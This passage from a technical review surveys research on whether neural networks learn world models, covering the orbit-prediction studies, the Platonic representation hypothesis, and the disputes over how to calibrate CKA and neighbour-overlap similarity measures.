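If the networks don't generalise by the true state, they may group together states that allow the same next moves, as Vafa and colleagues suspected. Predicting the next move never requires telling such states apart. On a line of five positions, for example, a counter at position 2, 3 or 4 can move left or right, so those three positions would fall into one group.

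To test this, the team calculated the D-IB score separately for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 on the first kind and 0.63 on the second. On the line, it scored 0.63 and 0.71. All five networks scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves in both worlds, so they were more likely to confuse those states.

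The gap may instead come from similarity between the states themselves. The three middle positions are on average 1.3 steps apart, compared with 2.3 for the other pairs. Othello boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common. A network that represented the full state and tended to give similar states similar labels would therefore also produce a gap.

Another experiment supports the team's explanation more directly. When they fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had recovered enough of the board to play the next move. This may also explain why the Manhattan networks nearly always chose a legal next turn but treated the same corner as two different places.

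### Why the network missed gravity

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the planetary network had failed and whether small changes would fix it. They started with the 7,000 bins. The network represents each bin by an embedding, a list of numbers that is random before training. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space, but their embeddings start out no more alike than those of any other two bins, so the network has to learn from the data that they are close together.

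The team examined the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released and looked for a direction in its embeddings that matched the real coordinates. The best one had an R² of about 0.86, so the embeddings captured the rough layout of space but not the fine detail. When the team mapped a circular orbit into them, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network can hardly work out a force that depends on distance without accurate distances. Later layers could have combined the embeddings into a better map, since the network located planets very accurately. But a poor starting map would explain why it struggled to learn forces from few examples.

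Experiments with simple waves showed what improves the map. For a vocabulary of $V$ bins and $D$ training tokens, the remaining error followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the data cuts the error to about 45 per cent of its previous value, and halving the number of bins cuts it to about 40 per cent. Increasing the embedding size beyond eight numbers per bin did not help.

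Liu and colleagues then removed the bins and let the network read and predict coordinates as continuous numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked worse. Small errors accumulate when the network continues an orbit from its own predictions, and the planet ends up in the sun or flies off into space. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the input positions during training while still requiring the correct next position, so the network learned to correct for errors in its input. With the right amount of noise, it beat the version with bins at every amount of training data they tried.

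### Ellipses or forces

Even with an accurate map and stable predictions, the network still didn't learn Newton's law. The change that made the difference was to the context length, the number of past positions the network can use. In Newtonian mechanics, the last two positions are enough if the force at each place is known. Where $\vec{a}$ is the acceleration due to the sun and $\Delta t$ the time between steps, the next position is approximately

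$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} + \vec{a}(\vec{r}_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

For example, take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, with time steps of 0.2 and units in which the sun's pull at that distance is 1. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If it kept going in a straight line, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull shifts it by 0.04 towards the centre, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A Keplerian method instead fits an ellipse to all the positions so far and moves the planet further along it, without calculating the force.

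Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look in their activations for Newtonian quantities (the size and direction of the force) and Keplerian ones (the length, width and orientation of the ellipse). The table gives approximate R² values from the best layer.

| Context | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

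At intermediate context lengths, the force became steadily harder to read from the network as the context grew, and the ellipse became easier. The long-context network predicted orbits more accurately, even though its representation was further from Newton's law. Liu and colleagues think it was more accurate because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Training for accuracy alone therefore does not favor Newton's law.

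The table also shows that a single successful probe establishes little. If the researchers had tested only for force in the long-context network, they would have found it with an R² of 0.9 and might have concluded that the network computes gravity. Some of this success is unsurprising, because every orbit in their data circles the same sun, so the force depends only on the planet's position. Comparing the two networks gives more convincing evidence than either score alone, but that evidence is still correlational, because the researchers did not edit the force in the activations and check whether the predicted path changed.

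### How much the fix depends on knowing the answer

Limiting the model to two positions is a general constraint that refers to neither gravity nor ellipses. In the ICML version of *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu's team argue that researchers using such constraints "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". But the team chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs exactly two. Someone studying an unknown system could try many context lengths, but choosing by accuracy would lead her to the longest. She also would not know which quantities to probe for, as they acknowledge.

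Two positions are also enough to predict the next one only because the sun's mass never changes in Liu and colleagues' data. In the original experiment, some suns were ten times as heavy as others, so the same two positions could lead to different third positions, and a network would need at least three to infer how strongly the sun pulls. The short-context result therefore comes from an easier problem than the one the first network failed on. Liu and colleagues also didn't fine-tune their networks on new tasks, so it remains unclear whether the Newtonian one would pass the inductive bias probe.

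Liu's blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* argues against the conclusion that the original network has no world model. People can predict the flight of a ball without knowing any equations, presumably by continuing its curve, and Liu considers the Keplerian method of fitting ellipses just as legitimate. This bears on fragmentation because a network that fits ellipses uses one consistent procedure for every orbit, not a collection of unrelated rules. But his team found the ellipses in their own networks, which read continuous coordinates. They examined only the embeddings of the network that Vafa and colleagues trained, so that network could still use either a single procedure or unrelated rules.

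Liu's remedies partly address the problem of needing to know the answer in advance. He suggests training on more varied tasks, because ellipses can't describe chaotic motion, while Newton's laws cover both chaotic and elliptical motion. This would favor a network that uses forces, without anyone choosing a context length for it. Forces act from moment to moment, but the meaning of a scene can depend on much earlier events, so he advises restricting some attention heads to recent steps instead of putting a hard limit on the whole model's context. A model that follows Mara's keys would need both recent and earlier context, because the keys fall according to the present moment and her belief depends on what she saw before she left.

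### Later experiments

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained a transformer of almost the same size on planetary orbits and kept the bins and the next-token objective. During training, they also had it predict each planet's angular momentum, a quantity that stays constant along an orbit. The orbits it generated improved, even though the part that predicted angular momentum was not used to generate them. A network with bins and a long context can therefore still benefit from physics if someone supplies the right quantity to learn. Christou and colleagues also warn that a network can get better at predicting a physical quantity without producing more reliable long forecasts.

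Some networks arrive at a physicist's method without such help. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and fundamental physics, describes a study of a transformer trained on oscillators, such as weights on springs. The researchers found that the transformer computes a matrix exponential, the standard tool for calculating an oscillator's future state from its present one. They used two correlational tests and two causal ones, so their evidence goes beyond the linear probes in the planetary study. But an oscillator is much easier to model than a planet, because its equation is linear and the same matrix works wherever the weight is.

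## Whether different networks arrive at the same representation

Of the networks trained on planetary orbits, the short-context one represented motion mainly through forces and the long-context one mainly through ellipses. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) expect such differences to shrink as networks become more capable. They hypothesize that networks approach a shared model of reality even if their training data and objectives differ. This model represents which events happen in the world and how often they occur together.

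The Platonic representation hypothesis takes its name from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects. In this analogy, a photograph of a kettle and a sentence about it are both shadows of the kettle. If a vision model learns enough from images and a language model learns enough from text, the hypothesis predicts that they will represent kettles in similar ways, even though neither was trained on the other's kind of data.

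### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures that push networks toward the same representation, one of which is the number of tasks a network must perform. Many representations are good enough for telling cats from dogs, but fewer of them also help with judging distances and reading road signs, so fewer would suit a network that does all three. This argument assumes that one representation serves all the tasks. A network with a separate mechanism for each task could perform them all without a common representation, and the Claude model that kept two records of a passage's language did something like this on a small scale.

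Greater capacity can also push networks toward the same representation. If one representation is best, two large networks are more likely to be able to express it, whereas two small ones may settle on different compromises. But many representations may be equally good. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, from different random starting weights. With ordinary gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs met the researchers' standard for agreement on neighbours or distances, however much data they used.

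The third pressure, a preference for simple solutions, could determine which of several equally good representations a network learns. Designers introduce some of this preference, for instance through weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. When Shi and colleagues added weight decay, their pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 training examples upwards. In this very simple network, the training method mattered more than the amount of data.

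### Measuring similarity

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same $n$ inputs and compare which inputs each network represents similarly. They can't compare the networks unit by unit, because the networks may have different numbers of units and unit 12 in one has no particular counterpart in the other.

Neighbour overlap does this with lists of nearest neighbours. Let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ inputs whose activations in network A are closest to those of input $i$. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common:

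$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)\right|$$

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses the whole pattern of relations. For each network, the researcher subtracts the average activations from those of every input, then takes the inner product of each pair of inputs. This gives a table $\bar K$ with high values for pairs the network treats as alike. CKA measures how well the two tables match:

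$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_A(i,j)\,\bar K_B(i,j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_A(i,j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_B(i,j)^2}}$$

Both scores are 1 for a perfect match, but they can differ widely for the same two networks. Here are two invented networks that each represent six words, using one number per word.

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 10 |
| Dog | 1 | 11 |
| Car | 10 | 0 |
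| Bus | 11 | 1 |
| Rose | 20 | 20 |
| Tulip | 21 | 21 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap at $k=1$ is 1. CKA is only 0.25 because network A places the vehicles between the animals and the flowers, while network B places the animals in the middle.

### Photographs and captions

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had more similar representations, as measured by neighbour overlap, than models that did badly. But vision models learn from similar material, so comparing them with language models is a harder test of the hypothesis.

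Researchers compared vision and language models using captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models, then checked whether an image's neighbours, the images a model represented as most similar to it, matched the neighbours of its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. Language models whose representations were closer to those of DINOv2, one of the vision models, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

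The overlap reached only 0.16, which means that the two models agreed on average on between one and two of each input's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference. Some of it probably comes from the captions, which leave out most of what a picture shows. Scores rose when the team used longer, more detailed captions.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two networks can't converge fully if their data contain different information. For example, no picture expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description of a solar eclipse does not convey what it is like to watch one. They also note that robotics has shown no comparable convergence so far, and that a system built for one narrow job may do better with shortcuts that other systems don't need. Some of the convergence may come from the researchers, who favour similar designs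 and hardware and often try to build systems that imitate people.

### What the networks would be converging on

Huh and colleagues offer one mathematical account of the shared representation. They imagine a world of separate events in which every way of observing, such as a camera or a written diary, records each event without losing any information. They then consider a contrastive learner, which learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs chosen at random. Up to a constant, the inner product of two observations in the ideal learner equals their pointwise mutual information:

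$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)}$$

Suppose a kettle is present at 1 per cent of all moments but at 20 per cent of the moments close to a teapot's appearance. Their PMI is $\log 20$, or about 3.0. The camera and the diary record the same events, so both learners arrive at this value, and they also agree on every other pair.

Some evidence for this also comes from outside the imaginary world. Huh and colleagues derived one map of colours from how often colours occur together in photographs, and others from language models trained on text. All the maps roughly matched how similar people judge colours to be.

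Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that PMI explains the convergence of real networks. Frequencies differ between training sets. A network would also have to fit a table of billions of items into a few thousand dimensions, which is possible only if the table has a special structure, and nobody has shown that it does. In addition, the proof is about certain contrastive learners, and it is unclear how relevant it is to a language model that predicts the next token.

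*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that representations cannot converge to a statistical model of reality, because such a model is not itself a representation. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, but it has less force against the PMI argument, which identifies a particular table of similarities that the networks would share.

A more practical problem is deciding when two representations count as the same. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show that the answer depends heavily on which differences we ignore. If we ignore any difference that an invertible linear transformation could remove, almost any two networks match when each has at least as many units as there are test inputs, even if they have learned nothing in common. If we ignore only rotations, reflections and shifts, networks must agree on the exact distances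 between inputs, which networks of different sizes generally can't do. Neighbour overlap and CKA fall between these extremes, since both also ignore a uniform change of scale. Yao and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify which differences to ignore.

### Similarity by chance

A similarity score is also hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated networks would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that this baseline rises with network size for many popular measures, including CKA, so larger networks can appear to converge even when they have nothing in common.

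The baseline for neighbour overlap is the overlap expected by chance. Each input has $n-1$ possible neighbours, and network B's list contains $k$ of them. If the two networks' lists are unrelated, each neighbour on A's list has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of also being on B's. For 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs, the expected overlap is 10/1,000, or 0.01, however many units the networks have.

CKA behaves differently. When Shi and colleagues pair the inputs of two networks at random, the expected score is

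$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}_A\,\text{PR}_B}}{n-1}$$

where PR is the participation ratio, a measure of how many directions the activations really use. It is 100 if they vary equally in 100 directions and close to 1 if nearly all the variation lies along one. For $d$ units with independent Gaussian activations, it is about $(n-1)d/(d+n-1)$. If both networks have this width, the formula simplifies to roughly $r/(1+r)$, where $r = d/(n-1)$. The table gives the values for 1,001 inputs.

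| Units per network | $r$ | Chance CKA | Chance overlap, 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 8,000 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Two networks with random activations can thus score 0.89. In a space with far more dimensions than inputs, random points are all about equally far apart. Each input is therefore listed in both networks' tables as similar to itself and equally unlike everything else, so the tables match. Gröger and colleagues calculate that the ratio of dimensions to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the vision-language comparison. Real activations usually vary more in some directions than in others, which lowers the baseline score, but the baseline still differs from network to network.

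Depth also inflates the scores. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 40 have 1,600. The best of 1,600 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 144. Gröger and colleagues show that this inflation grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. This growth is slow, but deeper networks also tend to be wider, so the effects of depth and width compound.

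### Calibration and the Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues remove both effects by measuring the baseline directly:

1. Calculate the score for the real pairs of images and captions, including the search for the best layers.
2. Shuffle the captions, using the same shuffle for every layer, so that each image has a random caption. Repeat the whole calculation, including the search.
3. Do this many times, for example 200, and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed.
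4. Rescale the real score $s$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match remains 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Shuffling leaves each network's activations unchanged and breaks only the link between the two networks. A raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55 is corrected to 0.11, while a raw overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 is corrected to 0.14. The raw overlap is much lower than the raw CKA, but it is stronger evidence of a real relationship.

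They applied this to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, using 1,024 images and captions. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the pairs' similarity and the language models' capability, where 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

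Procrustes distance, like CKA, compares the overall arrangement of the inputs. Both measures lost about half their correlation with capability, while neighbour overlap kept all of it. A version of CKA that considers only very close inputs showed no similarity after calibration, so the networks seemed to match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours are. Comparing language models with video models produced the same contrast, as long as the video models were large enough.

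Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which they present as a refinement of the Platonic one. Under it, networks converge on shared neighbourhoods, meaning which items are near each other. Two networks with the same overall arrangement must also have the same neighbours, but the animal, vehicle and flower example shows that networks can have the same neighbours and different overall arrangements. They describe their result as a lack of evidence for global convergence, not proof against it. This caution is sensible because a correlation of 0.45 remains.

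### Can calibration hide a real trend?

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself may have removed the global trend. When researchers calibrate the maximum similarity over all layers, the threshold depends on the highest chance score of any layer. That layer may not be the one that best matches the other network, so they may subtract one layer's baseline from another layer's similarity.

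The following invented figures compare two language models with the same vision model, taking the chance scores as thresholds.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| CKA at the best-matching layer | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Chance score at that layer | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Highest chance score at any layer | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Calibrated at the best-matching layer | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Calibrated as a maximum | 0.22 | 0.12 |

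The larger model is more similar to the vision model at the layer that matters, but it looks less similar in the last row because one of its other layers has a high baseline.

Shi and colleagues tested whether this happens in four families of language models. The table shows how closely the highest CKA score followed model size within each family.

| Family | Raw maximum | Calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|
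| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

The criticism is convincing in principle. Calibrating the maximum accounts for the search over pairs of layers, so it is a sound way to test whether two networks share anything, but a poor way to compare how much different pairs of networks share. The evidence on real models is thin, however. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends each rest on three model sizes, too few for statistical significance. The LLaMA-1 trend also reversed when the team calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum, contrary to their prediction.

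Huh and colleagues clip extreme activation values before they compare networks. When Shi's team left out this step, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer reversed, going from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So even the trend that survives calibration can depend on a technical choice that has little to do with models of reality.

Measured overlap also depends on the number of test inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and others, 2026) found that neighbour overlap between vision and language models collapses on larger sets of images, and inferred that the shared structure is coarse. Shi's team saw the same decline, with typical overlap among ten neighbours falling from 0.091 for 256 images to 0.0085 for 16,384. But the ten nearest neighbours among 16,384 images are much closer together than the ten nearest among 256, so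 the networks must agree on finer distinctions in the larger test. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images, the overlap remained nearly stable.

The overlap expected by chance also falls as the set grows, in this case from 0.039 to 0.0006. The measured overlap was about twice the chance level in the small set and about 14 times in the large one. Researchers cannot compare convergence across studies using either the raw score or its ratio to chance unless they also report the size of the test.

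### Neighbours, trees and distances

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object to the Aristotelian hypothesis for a different reason. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them, so either contrast could explain a difference between their scores. To separate the two explanations, the team needed a global measure that ignores exact distances.

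You and colleagues compared networks using minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree links all the inputs, directly or indirectly, with the shortest possible total length. For $n$ inputs the tree has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees. After calibration, all 204 vision-language pairs shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally increased with model size. They conclude that networks converge globally as well as locally, but on relations rather than distances.

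The trees may capture less global structure than they seem to. A minimum spanning tree always connects each input to its nearest neighbour, so much of it repeats local information. In the six-word example, both trees link cat to dog, car to bus and rose to tulip. These are three of the five connections in each tree, so the score is 0.6 even though the two connections that join the groups differ between the networks.

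Shi and colleagues found much the same in real models, where nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the connections that two trees shared. In nearly every pair, the networks also shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, which is some evidence of a common global structure. It is still unclear whether this additional sharing grows with model size. The high proportion of nearest-neighbour links also makes it less surprising that the tree score and neighbour overlap correlated at 0.968 across You and colleagues' 204 pairs.

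Their results on distance are more informative. They gave each shared connection a weight that shrinks as the two networks disagree about its length, after putting both networks on a common scale:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\left|\log D_A - \log D_B\right|}{t}\right)$$

A smaller $t$ makes the test stricter. If the two lengths differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 for $t=1$, 0.39 for $t=0.1$ and less than 0.0001 for $t=0.01$. At $t=0.01$, neighbour overlap and tree overlap both fell to between 5 and 6 per cent of their original values. Any strict test lowers the scores, as You and colleagues point out, so the fall alone proves little. But the scores also rose less steeply with model size as the test became stricter, which suggests that more capable networks don't come to agree on distances as much as on neighbours.

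### An explanation from shared attributes

Bangachev and colleagues explain how two networks could agree on neighbours and still disagree about distances. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents an object as a weighted sum of directions for its attributes:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_{i \in Z(x)} m_i(x)\,a_i + \text{noise}$$

$Z(x)$ is the set of attributes that object $x$ has, such as "red" and "flower" for a rose, and it is the same for every network. The directions $a_i$ and the weights $m_i$ depend on the network. A tulip shares many attributes with a rose, so the two stay close whether a network gives more weight to colour or to shape, though the exact distance changes with the weights.

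To test this, the team used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set, here 16,384. If the attributes are what networks share, these sparse descriptions should match better across networks than the original activations do. They usually did, especially when one network worked with images and the other with text. Most of the exceptions were pairs that worked with the same kind of data.

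The noise term should be smaller for objects a network has seen often, because the network should represent them more accurately. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common English words than on rare ones. Their disagreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as expected from ordinary sampling error. This gives a simple reason why larger models look more alike. Developers usually train them on more data, so their representations contain less noise.

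Bangachev and colleagues also dispute Gröger's explanation of the effect of width. Gröger's team illustrated it with random matrices, but real activations are structured. Bangachev and colleagues argue that a wider network has room to keep its attribute directions further apart, so they interfere less and the true pattern shows more clearly. Wider networks did have less overlap between attribute directions, although their raw activations were no closer to right angles. Some of the higher similarity of wide networks could therefore be real. This doesn't undermine calibration, because shuffling measures the chance score of the actual activations without assuming they are random. Bangachev and colleagues tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems.

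### What is agreed and what is disputed

Despite the argument over measures, the 2026 studies all find that vision and language models share more neighbours than chance can explain, and that raw CKA scores from networks of different widths are not comparable. None of them finds close agreement on distances. The results therefore support a weaker claim than the original hypothesis, whose PMI argument implies that ideal networks would match on every distance. The original evidence also came from neighbour overlap, and Bangachev and colleagues point out that Huh's team had seen only a very weak trend with CKA.

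Researchers still disagree about whether the global arrangement of inputs becomes more alike as models improve. Gröger's team find little evidence that it does, You's team find evidence in spanning trees, and Shi's team consider the question open. The results fit Shi's position best, because the answer changes with the layer, the preprocessing and the order of the calculations. Researchers also haven't settled why networks share neighbourhoods, or whether they use what they share when they produce their answers.

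Most of this evidence comes from photographs, captions, short videos and single words. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to networks that predict how a visual scene will change, and reports that their representations partly converge, within limits that depend on their architecture. As Yao and colleagues point out, two networks can match on one set of inputs and differ on another. Similar representations of kettles and roses in pictures are therefore weak evidence that two networks would also represent Mara, her keys and the transparent box similarly.

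## What shared representations contain and whether models use them

Two language models might group the same questions in the same way and still answer them by unrelated methods. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether models with similar activations also reason alike. They gave 16 language models 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The main comparisons used the 14 smaller models, which have up to 14 billion parameters. A problem counted as hard if at most four of these models solved it and as easy if at least ten did.

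### More alike when they fail

Usama and Chang found that two models' activations were more similar on hard problems (average CKA 0.897) than on easy ones (0.830). Pairs of models were also more similar on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on those where they gave the same answer (0.906). If networks converge because they represent reality well, we would expect the opposite, with activations matching best on problems the models can solve.

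Usama and Chang suggest that models focus their attention on a few relevant words in problems they can solve, each in its own way, but spread it over the whole text in problems they can't, which produces much the same mixture in every model. In six models they examined, attention was more spread out on harder problems. But the correlation was moderate, and they did not test whether changing the attention changes how similar the models are.

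The pattern also depends heavily on the subject.

| Subject | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Popular misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Common sense | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

So only two of the four subjects clearly show it, and mathematics shows the reverse. Usama and Chang think this is because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must work alike. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

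These are raw CKA scores, so width may inflate them. Under the formula for random activations, two unrelated networks would score about 0.88 on the 201 hard problems if each had 1,536 units, the width of the smallest Qwen model in the study, and 0.95 if each had 4,096. Real activations are less evenly spread, so their chance scores are lower, but 0.897 alone doesn't show how much the models have in common. CKA would also rise on hard problems if activations were more evenly spread there, even if the models agreed no better. Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem with width, and it gives some independent support for the finding. It was 0.645 on hard problems and 0.584 on easy ones, compared with 0.05 or less expected by chance.

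The models were more similar with random weights than after training, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. Their neighbour overlap was higher too, at 0.592 against 0.435, so width can't be the whole reason. An untrained transformer still mixes the words of a prompt together, so similarly worded prompts produce similar activations in all such networks. Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less similar. It may also replace close similarity based on wording with looser similarity based on meaning, and a similarity score doesn't distinguish the two.

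### Reading a problem and answering it

Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Similarity was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They infer that models read problems in similar ways but work out answers differently.

This may be right, but the last layers of a language model also prepare its next token, and each family of models has its own token vocabulary. Late activations could therefore differ even if two models reasoned identically. The figure of 0.274 is also hard to reconcile with the same paper's average CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers".

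The researchers also tested whether the models use what they share. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would get a problem right, then applied it to a second model. The probe was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome, so very little transferred between models. They then edited the activations to remove the directions that predicted correctness. This changed only 1.5 per cent of answers on problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5 per cent on problems that at least ten had solved.

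Only five problems had been solved by all 14 models, so the first figure is nearly useless. The second is more reliable, but it doesn't show that models ignore the representations they share. A signal that a question is difficult may have no role in answering it, just as a student's feeling that a test is too hard for her predicts her mistakes without causing them. A more relevant experiment would transfer the representation of something in the question, such as an object, from one model to another.

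### Moving a concept between models

Murphy and Brostow (2026) did this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. As in the study of Claude's workspace, they found the direction in a model's activations that promotes each word. They compared which words had similar directions in 23 language models from five families. In late layers, the average similarity between models of different families, measured by CKA, was 0.78, after a correction that puts unrelated networks at about zero. The score fell to 0.57 when they replaced the trained layers with random ones and kept only the trained output vocabulary, so by this measure, training makes models more alike.

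Next they looked for a single rotation that would turn one model's directions into another's, fitting it on 6,000 words and testing it on 300 others. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and much more so than "carburetor". The rotated directions reproduced such side effects fairly well. In late layers, their effects had a correlation of 0.72 with those of the model's own directions.

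The same technique worked between text and images. Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, received an image of two dogs side by side. The researchers took the difference between the representations of "elephant" and "dog" in a language model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to the left half of the image's representation. Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant on the left and a dog on the right. Across 24 pairs of objects and four source models, it named the new object in the altered half 92 per cent of the time.

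Qwen3-VL had been trained on images paired with text, which may have taught it to represent both in the same way. With image classifiers trained without text, a direction borrowed from another model had only 20 to 23 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own direction. About two-thirds of that effect also applied to related categories, so the borrowed direction represented something closer to "some kind of dog" than to a particular breed. Vision models that learn without labels matched language models in their activations but not in how those activations affect outputs. These models included DINOv2, which was part of the original evidence for the Platonic hypothesis.

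These experiments are good evidence that models trained to name things use a concept in some of the same ways and place it similarly among other concepts. The models could still reason differently. For example, adding "elephant" to a picture can have the same effect in two models that solve a science problem in different ways.

### Molecules, materials and proteins

Physics offers a test with more exact content than words and photographs. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of letters and symbols, others receive each atom's position in space, and a few are ordinary language models. The main measure was a version of CKA that counts only inputs that are close neighbours in both networks. It used 25 neighbours among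 50,000 structures, so hardly any of the agreement can be due to chance.

Models that read strings and models that read atomic positions represented small molecules in noticeably similar ways. Their similarity scores were higher than the best earlier scores between vision and language models. Protein sequence models and protein structure models scored nearly twice as high as the best pairs of string and atomic-position models did on small molecules. Language models given the strings also showed some similarity to the specialised models.

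Models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately also had representations more similar to that of the most accurate model. One exception was MACE-OFF, which predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them differently from the other accurate models. On a broader set of molecules, a model with a more typical representation did much better than MACE-OFF. This fits the idea that an unusual representation can work well in a narrow area and fail outside it, though one case is weak evidence.

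Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality, but their results on unfamiliar structures call for more caution. Most of the models that work from atomic positions had trained on materials. When the researchers gave these models large molecules of a kind they had not seen, nearly all of them predicted energies badly. Their activations still contained almost the same information, which left out features important for describing the molecules. On familiar materials, by contrast, the weaker models differed from one another.

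Models can therefore resemble each other because they have learned the same facts or missed the same ones. On the unfamiliar molecules, the models agreed less about close neighbours than on familiar ones, but more about the overall arrangement. A researcher who looked only at a global score might have mistaken this shared failure for convergence on the truth.

Even when models are accurate, the representations they share may not reflect reality. Most of the materials models learned energies from approximate quantum calculations rather than laboratory measurements, and many used the same approximation, so they could all converge on its errors.

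### Networks that predict the effects of actions

A world model has to represent change as well as the kind of state that a model of molecular energy describes. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* compares networks that predict what a camera will see after an action, such as a push on a rope. In each network, a fixed vision component turns the image into numbers, and a trained predictor uses these numbers and the action to predict the next set of numbers. The researchers combined the same type of predictor with seven vision components and trained each combination on five simulated tasks.

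Researchers measured how many neighbours each predictor shared with one that planned especially well. For predictors that used SigLIP or MAE, two vision components trained very differently, the overlap grew on most tasks during the first ten rounds of training. The overlap usually fell when the images first passed through a predictor, then recovered as the predictor learned, while the predictors generally did not become more like their own vision components. This suggests that the similarity was not simply left over from the vision components. With longer training, the overlap sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

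The predictor that used ResNet, an older design of vision network, remained dissimilar to the others. The researchers attribute this to its architecture, but it was also the worst planner on four of the five tasks, so poor learning could explain part of the gap. On the fifth task, a maze, it planned slightly better than three of the other predictors and still had the lowest similarity, which supports the researchers' explanation.

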